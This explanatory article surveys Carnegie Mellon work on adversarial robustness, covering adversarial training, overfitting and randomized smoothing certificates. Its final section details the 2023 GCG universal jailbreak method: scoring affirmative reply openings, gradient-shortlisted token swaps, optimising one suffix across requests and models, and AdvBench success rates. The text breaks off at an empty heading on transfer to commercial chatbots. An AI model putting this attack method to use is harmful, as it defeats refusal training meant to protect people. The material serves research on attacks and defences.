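# Carnegie Mellon's adversarial robustness research and the 2023 universal jailbreak paper

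## Adversarial examples and training models to resist them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research has used photographs. An attacker shifts the pixels of a correctly classified picture by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a simple classifier of handwritten digits fail on 99.9% of the images they altered, although people could still read the digits. Adversarial examples are a security concern because someone may attack a system in use. They are also of scientific interest because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, an attacker can often reduce a model of superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that such models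 reach their answers very differently from people.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) have published on adversarial examples since at least 2017, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter was involved in most of that work. Eric Wong and Leslie Rice worked with him on training classifiers to withstand attack, and Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld worked with him on proving that a classifier does so. In 2023 Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, another CMU computer scientist, turned to chatbots with Andy Zou, Zifan Wang (a CMU alumnus) and others. They used the same basic technique, which is to use a model's own gradients to search for the input that does the most damage. Refusal training fine-tunes a language model to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway.

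### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they have. For images, researchers usually cap the size of the change, measured in one of two main ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes. Ordinary digital images divide the brightness scale into 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Both are rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, left better measures of visual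 similarity to future research.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example built on one model also fools another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that this lets an attacker target a model without knowing its parameters. Such attacks tend to be weaker than white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained still classified 46% of test images correctly under their white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. Researchers call this percentage robust accuracy.

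Simple arithmetic shows how an adversarial example can fool a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and picks a class by the sign of the total. Suppose the total for an image is 0.3, where positive is correct, and the absolute values of the weights sum to 10. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.0314, and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The total falls by 0.0314 × 10, or about 0.314, which makes it negative and changes the class. In general, the largest possible shift is the ℓ∞ limit times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as the root of the problem, because an image has many pixels and tiny changes to all of them add up.

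If this classifier has 1,000 weights, each of size 0.01, random noise of 8/255 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by only about 0.01. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a shift of at most 0.16, so an attack within that limit cannot change how the same image is classified, although an attack under the ℓ∞ threat model can.

The formula can also prove robustness without testing any attacks. At an ℓ∞ limit of 7/255, the largest shift is about 0.275, less than 0.3, so no allowed change can flip the answer. Deep networks have no formula this simple, so testers usually run the strongest attacks available and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robustness, because a better attack may lower the count later. Better attacks broke many published defences, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter,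 2020) connects those failures with the growth of work on certificates, which prove that no change within the limit alters a prediction.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training carries no such proof for a deep network, but it has outlasted most other defences. The idea is to attack the model throughout its training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems, which for a set of training images take the form

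min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ]

where θ stands for the weights of the network f, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and ε for the limit on that change. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of each image, and the outer minimum picks the weights that make this worst-case loss small.

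The training program alternates between altering images to raise the loss and updating the model's weights to lower it. For each batch of images, it starts from some small change, often a random one, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. After several rounds of this search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), it holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights on them, as in ordinary training.

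If the inner search always found the worst case, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on those images. PGD can't guarantee this, because the loss has many separate peaks and the search may miss the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different peaks of very similar height, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

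A faster alternative is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step of full size ε. For a linear classifier, that step gives the exact worst-case perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one large step can miss adversarial examples that several small steps would find. Training on FGSM examples cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but multi-step attacks later defeated networks trained this way. Researchers therefore used PGD, even though an N-step search makes training roughly N times slower.

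### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point within the limit. The method reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 6 minutes. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, it reached 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single pass, had taken 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet to reach the same levels.

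Much of the saving behind the 6-minute figure came from general techniques for fast training, namely a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same techniques, PGD and "free" training each took about 17 minutes on CIFAR-10, so the single step itself made training nearly three times faster. On ImageNet, the one-step network was less accurate on ordinary images, at 60.9% against 64.4% for "free" training. One-step training still produced real robustness. For small digit classifiers, Wong and colleagues computed the exact share of images whose label would not flip under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, which was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD. Their CIFAR-10 model has since been tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and *Auto-ART* (2026) gives its score as 43.21%, not far below the original figure.

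Robustness depends heavily on where the step starts and how long it is. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a start from zero had 0% accuracy under PGD attack, while those trained with a random start had 44%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised this to 46%, but at 16/255 it fell to 0%. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a fairly robust network loses all its robustness to PGD but still resists the one-step attack. They attribute this to the full step from zero, which changes almost every pixel by exactly plus or minus ε. The network is never trained on the values in between, so it learns to resist only the extremes.

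The training loss does not reveal this, so a tester has to run a multi-step attack during training. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch at the end of each epoch and stopped when accuracy suddenly dropped, which kept 39% robust accuracy in the run that started at zero. Later work gives some reason to use a longer test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) recorded a fall from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch under ten-step PGD. When Pan examined the collapse more closely, robust accuracy measured with a weak three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack broke the model. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose. Pan also found that along the path from averaged weights that had stayed robust to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% while robustness fell by 69–77%, so the loss gave training almost no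 signal to move the weights back.

A random start does not fully solve the problem. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods under equal conditions, with the same small network and no extra data. The 2020 method averaged 43.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. Plain PGD training averaged 44.33%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Pan and Yao interpret the 2020 method's larger spread as a sign that some runs are prone to collapse. According to *SORA* (2026), researchers have also tried stronger noise, extra penalty terms and step sizes that adapt during training.

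### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also fail, but more slowly. Rice and colleagues found that during adversarial training, robust error on test images reaches its lowest point shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rises while the training loss keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Ordinary deep networks, by contrast, usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get worse, as they train towards zero error on the training images.

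| Dataset | Limit on the change | Robust test error at the end of training | Lowest robust test error during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 45.6% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 85.5% | 62.7% |

The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training instead of the last. The right-hand column slightly overstates the benefit, because Rice and colleagues picked that point using the test images. When they picked it using 1,000 held-out training images instead, a smaller CIFAR-10 network had 46.9% robust error, compared with 46.7% at its best, so very little of the gain came from using the test images.

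This cast doubt on claims that newer methods beat plain PGD training. The most prominent of these methods was TRADES (2019), which balances ordinary against robust accuracy and had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end and got 50.6%. They then stopped plain PGD training at its best point, using the same network design and attack as the TRADES paper, and got 42.3%. They reported that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. A new method therefore has to beat a baseline that also uses early stopping. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights or blending pairs of training images, did no better than early stopping when used alone. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping brought a clear improvement, to 40.2%.

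### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

All of those scores have since been surpassed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best entries on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, stood at 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher scores may exist elsewhere. Both leading entries use *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification applied to networks after adversarial training.

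Larger networks and more data explain much of the rise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic images. Pan and Yao worry that synthetic data on this scale blurs the distinction between training and test images and may inflate scores. In their own benchmark, which bans extra data, PGD training with averaged weights reaches 50.49%, and the best one-step methods come within half a point in less than half the time. On ImageNet, the newer training recipe in *EasyRobust* (2025) beats one-step training by 8.66 points and "free" training by 6.32 under AutoAttack, with the same type of network.

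Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel reports that the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 reaches 93.6% accuracy on these images, compared with 99.5% for the best conventional model. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Robust overfitting also persists, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Muon, a newer training algorithm, sped up the early phase of training but did not prevent the late decline. The researchers recommend stopping early based on robust validation accuracy, much as Rice and colleagues did in 2020.

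In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues still describe robustness to small image changes as "largely unsolved", and scale alone looks unlikely to solve it. Bartoldson and colleagues project that CIFAR-10 robustness will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. People themselves get only about 90% on the attacked images. In a small study, the researchers found that the attack had changed what roughly a tenth of the images appeared to show, so the original labels no longer fit. If that estimate holds, a model could score 100% against pixel changes of up to 8/255 only by agreeing with the wrong labels.

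## Proving a classifier robust with randomized smoothing

A certificate proves robustness for one input at a time. The usual measure for a whole test set is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof of robustness within a given radius.

### Bounding everything a network can output

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) certified networks by bounding all the outputs an attacker could produce. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the scores in the network's final layer can take a set of values. That set has a complicated shape because of the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Wong and Kolter replaced the bend in each unit with a triangle that contains it. The resulting set is larger than the true one,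 but it is convex (it has no dents), so linear programming can find its worst point. If the correct class still has the highest score there, no allowed change can alter the prediction. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the worst point may lie in the part that the triangles added.

Solving a linear program for every image and every other class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead computed a slightly weaker but still valid bound with one backward pass through a modified copy of the network, and they trained the network to improve that bound. On handwritten digits, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, they proved that no attack could raise the error above 5.82%. A PGD attack reached 4.11%, so the true worst case lay between the two. Error on unaltered digits was 1.80%, compared with 1.07% with ordinary training.

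Training took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Computing the bounds takes a pass through the network for every input value, and more passes for every ReLU unit whose input could be either positive or negative. A standard ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values, and Wong and Kolter called the computation "completely infeasible" at that scale.

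### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It takes any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g that works by voting. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian: it shifts each pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In symbols,

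g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

A small change to x moves the cloud of noisy copies a short distance. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote shares cannot change much, however erratic f is.

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first turned this idea into a provable defence, PixelDP, and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. They borrowed their proof from differential privacy, a theory of protecting individuals' data. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Both guarantees were loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the proof showed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius anyone can prove from the vote shares alone.

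Suppose f assigns at least a share pA of the noisy copies to the winning class and at most pB to any other class. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. If all the remaining votes might go to a single rival class, then pB = 1 − pA and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5, a winning share of 0.90 gives a radius of about 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives about 1.16. These radii assume pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, a change of size 1.0 could alter one value by all 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

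### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is short when there are only two classes, A and B. We know only that f returns A for at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. For a given change δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the f that meets the pA condition at x but returns A for the smallest possible share of copies of x + δ.

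The worst f must return A on a region that contains a fraction pA of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one, so the region should consist of the points where the new cloud's density is lowest relative to the old one's. That ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, A on the near side and B on the far side. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests.

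For the near side to hold a share pA of the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Shifting the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 size of δ, reduces A's share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.90, for instance, a change of size 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the votes.

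The same construction shows that the bound is tight. The linear f fits the known vote share, and a change just larger than the radius, straight towards its boundary, flips the answer, so proving a larger radius requires knowing more about f. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

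### From the theorem to a working procedure

The first step in building the classifier is to choose σ. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Larger images tolerate more noise because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of it. Doubling both width and height allows twice the σ and twice the radius. The next step is to train the base classifier on images with noise of the same σ, since a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy ones. Training with a different σ lowers certified accuracy, and too little noise seems to lower it more than too much.

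To certify an image, the program runs f on 100 noisy copies and takes the most common answer as its guess for the winning class. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class and computes a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), using the bound for pA. With σ = 0.5 and 99,000 votes for the winner, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius about 1.15, slightly less than the 1.16 it would be if pA were known to be 0.99.

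Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that label's true share could be slightly below one, and the best lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This caps the radius at about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.3σ.

Making a prediction without a certificate takes far fewer copies. The program compares the votes for the top two classes and abstains if the leader's margin could plausibly be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate.

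### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images using ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the base classifier. The table gives the best σ for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 29% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

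Certifying larger radii therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures as well. Because of the sampling cap, no image can receive a radius above about 1.9 when σ = 0.50, so certified accuracy falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, where older certificates could also be computed, smoothing did better than an improved version of the convex bound at all but the smallest radii, even when both used the same small network. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the older training method, which constrains a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. Smoothing does not constrain the base classifier this way. However, its certificates hold only with high probability, while those from the convex bound are certain.

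### Denoisers and larger classifiers

Training on noise requires retraining the classifier for each σ. In 2020 Hadi Salman, Kolter and others avoided this with denoised smoothing, which places a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined. But their custom denoisers were not very good, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

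*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The team, which included Rice, Kolter and Mingjie Sun of CMU, found the point in the model's noise schedule that matches σ and removed all the noise in a single pass. A diffusion model normally works in many small steps, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model tends to add sharp details that were not in the original. A single pass gives a blurrier but more faithful picture. With no retraining, the system certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and classified 82.8% of unaltered images correctly. It did less well under heavy noise, where even a single pass can produce features of the wrong class. At radius 3.0 it certified 13.1% of images, against 23.4% for the best earlier method.

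Much of the gain at small radii seems to come from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT, a network with 305 million parameters that was pretrained on extra data. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained BEiT on noisy images using the 2019 method, without a denoiser, and reached 70.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With ResNet-50, they measured 49.0% for diffusion denoising and 48.6% for noise training. At that radius, then, the denoiser's main advantage is that the classifier doesn't need retraining.

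DiffSmooth combines the two approaches. It denoises each noisy copy, adds a second, usually weaker round of noise to produce up to 21 new copies, and averages a noise-trained classifier's answers over them before the main vote. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%, although their own results include earlier methods at up to 38.4%. The extra copies take less time than denoising. With ResNet-50, certifying an ImageNet image took 564 seconds with one extra copy and 776 seconds with 21, including 553 seconds for denoising in each case.

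In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed the denoiser's mistakes by changing how the classifier is trained. They searched for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. This is close to adversarial training, with the noise chosen adversarially.

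| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues (BEiT) | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The results in the last two rows are too close to rank, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, which leaves a margin of error of up to about ten points. They also compared their ImageNet results only with diffusion denoising.

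Heavy noise also hurts performance outside classification. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, used diffusion denoising to protect DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and tested the defense with attacks instead of certificates. Heavy noise blocked all three attacks they tried. On clean images, it worsened performance by 14–33% on classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and by up to 57% on depth estimation. Weak noise barely affected performance on clean images, but one attack still cut classification accuracy to 2.2%.

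Other work tries to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the 2019 method takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions statistically. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly tenfold faster certification by treating the network as linear near each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does not use the same σ for every image, so one system can do well at both small and large radii.

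### Certificates without sampling

A different line of work builds networks whose outputs provably cannot change quickly. If the gap between the top two scores can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, then an image whose top score leads by m has a certified radius of m/K. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the result is certain. Early bounds of this kind were very loose for large networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade of work on layers that limit K while keeping the network accurate.

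CMU researchers Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced globally robust networks in 2021, where "global" refers to a bound K that holds for all inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026), which Fredrikson co-authored, extends the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

*LipNeXt* argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and lowering that chance takes many more noisy copies. The computation needed for sampling is a serious drawback, but the objection about error is weaker, because the allowed error can be cut sharply without more copies. With 100,000 copies, cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and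 colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet barely depended on the error rate they chose.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, and the ℓ2 radii achieved on ImageNet are small when an attacker can alter the whole picture. Changing each of an image's roughly 150,000 values by one brightness step produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. The ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 often used in adversarial training on ImageNet allows changes with an ℓ2 size of 6, twice the largest radius in either table. Some attacks do not fit such limits. Wong and Kolter cite manufactured glasses that fooled face recognition software and simple rotations and shifts of an image that fooled other networks.

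A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the smoothed ImageNet classifier gave the wrong class for 30% of unaltered images, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a correct one. Testers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the true labels, but users of the system normally do not.

An attacker can also make the prediction program abstain most of the time without changing the winning class, because a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

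### Why the proof does not carry over to free text

The theorem requires that inputs be made of real numbers, that the noise be Gaussian, and that changes to the input be limited by ℓ2 distance. A written prompt meets none of these conditions directly, since no text lies partway between one word and another. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, and a program could add noise to those, but replacing one word can change the numbers by more than the certificate covers. Adding text also changes the length of the input, and ℓ2 distance is not defined between inputs of different lengths.

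Smoothing can use other kinds of random change. SmoothLLM, a later defence for chatbots, randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the responses. A proof for this kind of defence still needs a limit on what the attacker may write. For photographs, a small pixel change is a reasonable limit because the picture should still look the same to a person. The size of a change does not give a similar limit for text, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. Someone attacking a chatbot also doesn't need to keep the prompt close to any original, and can add as much text as the system accepts.

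## The 2023 universal jailbreak paper: method, results and reception

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had written a program that finds adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. A single suffix could work on many different requests, which makes the attack universal, and it often worked on chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind joined as authors in a revised version that December.

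### Why earlier automated attacks failed

People had been writing jailbreaks by hand for months, but programs were much worse at it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, released a month earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, could make models produce a few toxic words. With the attack text placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. GBDA's success rates were 16% on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

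Existing attacks had low success rates against Vicuna, either because its training had worked or because the attacks were too weak. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test cases known to have solutions, and the attacks failed to find those solutions. The low success rates were therefore not evidence of robustness. The researchers easily broke models that accept both images and text by altering the images, and they conjectured that better text attacks would work too.

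Text is harder to search than pictures because it has no in-between values. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues suggest there is also a historical reason, which is that earlier text attacks mostly aimed to fool classifiers and had to preserve the text's meaning, so they couldn't use gibberish. Attacks on chatbots don't have this restriction.

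### How the search works

Zou and colleagues called their search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its components already existed in similar forms, and the researchers credit its success to combining them.

The search needs a number that shows how close a suffix is to working. Scoring a complete harmful answer would be a poor choice, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix built to produce one of them might not work on other requests. GCG scores only the opening of the reply. For each request there is a short target opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token, so the loss is

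L(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −[ log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … ]

where x is the request, s is the suffix and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target opening. If the model gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is about 1.0. If refusal training has pushed the first probability down to 0.001, the loss is about 7.2. The program can compute this in one pass through the model, without generating a reply.

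This loss does not reward harmful content. The method relies on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has begun to agree, which Carlini and colleagues had also observed. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) linked this tendency to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline but does not erase what the model learned from internet text.

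The program lowers the loss by swapping tokens. The model represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Treating those entries as if they could take any value lets the program compute a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if a position held slightly more of one token and slightly less of another. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate is unreliable for a complete swap, much as a single large FGSM step is unreliable in a deep image network. GCG therefore uses the gradients only to make a shortlist of promising swaps. It draws a random sample from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix to find the actual loss, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats.

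Some rival methods search among the continuous numbers that a model uses to represent words, then convert the result back into tokens. Kolter says a good solution in that space almost never corresponds to real words. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, is much closer to GCG. Both use gradients to shortlist token swaps and then check the actual loss, but AutoPrompt first picks one position in the text and tests swaps only there, while GCG considers every position at each step.

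Suppose a suffix has three positions, and the best available swaps would lower the loss by 0.6 at the first, 0.1 at the second and nothing at the third. AutoPrompt can make the largest improvement only when it picks the first position, so if it picks at random, its average gain is at most about 0.23. GCG can make that improvement at any step, as long as its sample includes the right swap. Both methods run the model on the same number of candidates per step, so they require about the same amount of computation.

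To make a suffix universal, the program adds up the losses over many requests and several models and keeps the swap that most reduces the total:

min over s of Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ( yⱼ | xⱼ, s )

Here m runs over the models and j over the requests, each with its own target opening yⱼ. A string that exploits a quirk of one request or model reduces the total only slightly, so the search favours strings that work across many requests and models.

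### AdvBench and the white-box results

Zou and colleagues also built AdvBench, a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The second contains 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers wrote some examples of each kind and used a model without refusal training to generate more.

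The test for behaviours sometimes needs human judgement, and it measures whether the model complies, not whether its answer is dangerous. On stage in December, Kolter got ChatGPT to explain how to commit a minor crime and said he had no idea whether the instructions were correct.

The researchers first attacked two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the models' weights. For the universal attack, they built one suffix using 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others. All the methods in the table used the same target openings.

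| Model | Method | Exact strings | Behaviours, a separate suffix for each | Universal suffix, 25 training behaviours | Universal suffix, 100 held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
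| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Searching every position gave no advantage on Vicuna's held-out behaviours, where AutoPrompt also reached 98%. It helped on harder targets, namely the exact strings and Llama 2, which Meta had designed to have stronger safeguards. AutoPrompt's success on Vicuna also suggests that the target openings account for much of the progress since Carlini and colleagues' test a month earlier, although that test required particular toxic words. The openings were not enough by themselves, since PEZ and GBDA mostly failed even with them.

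On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes built for individual requests worked on 56%. Each universal figure comes from a single suffix, so another run of the search could give a noticeably different result.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

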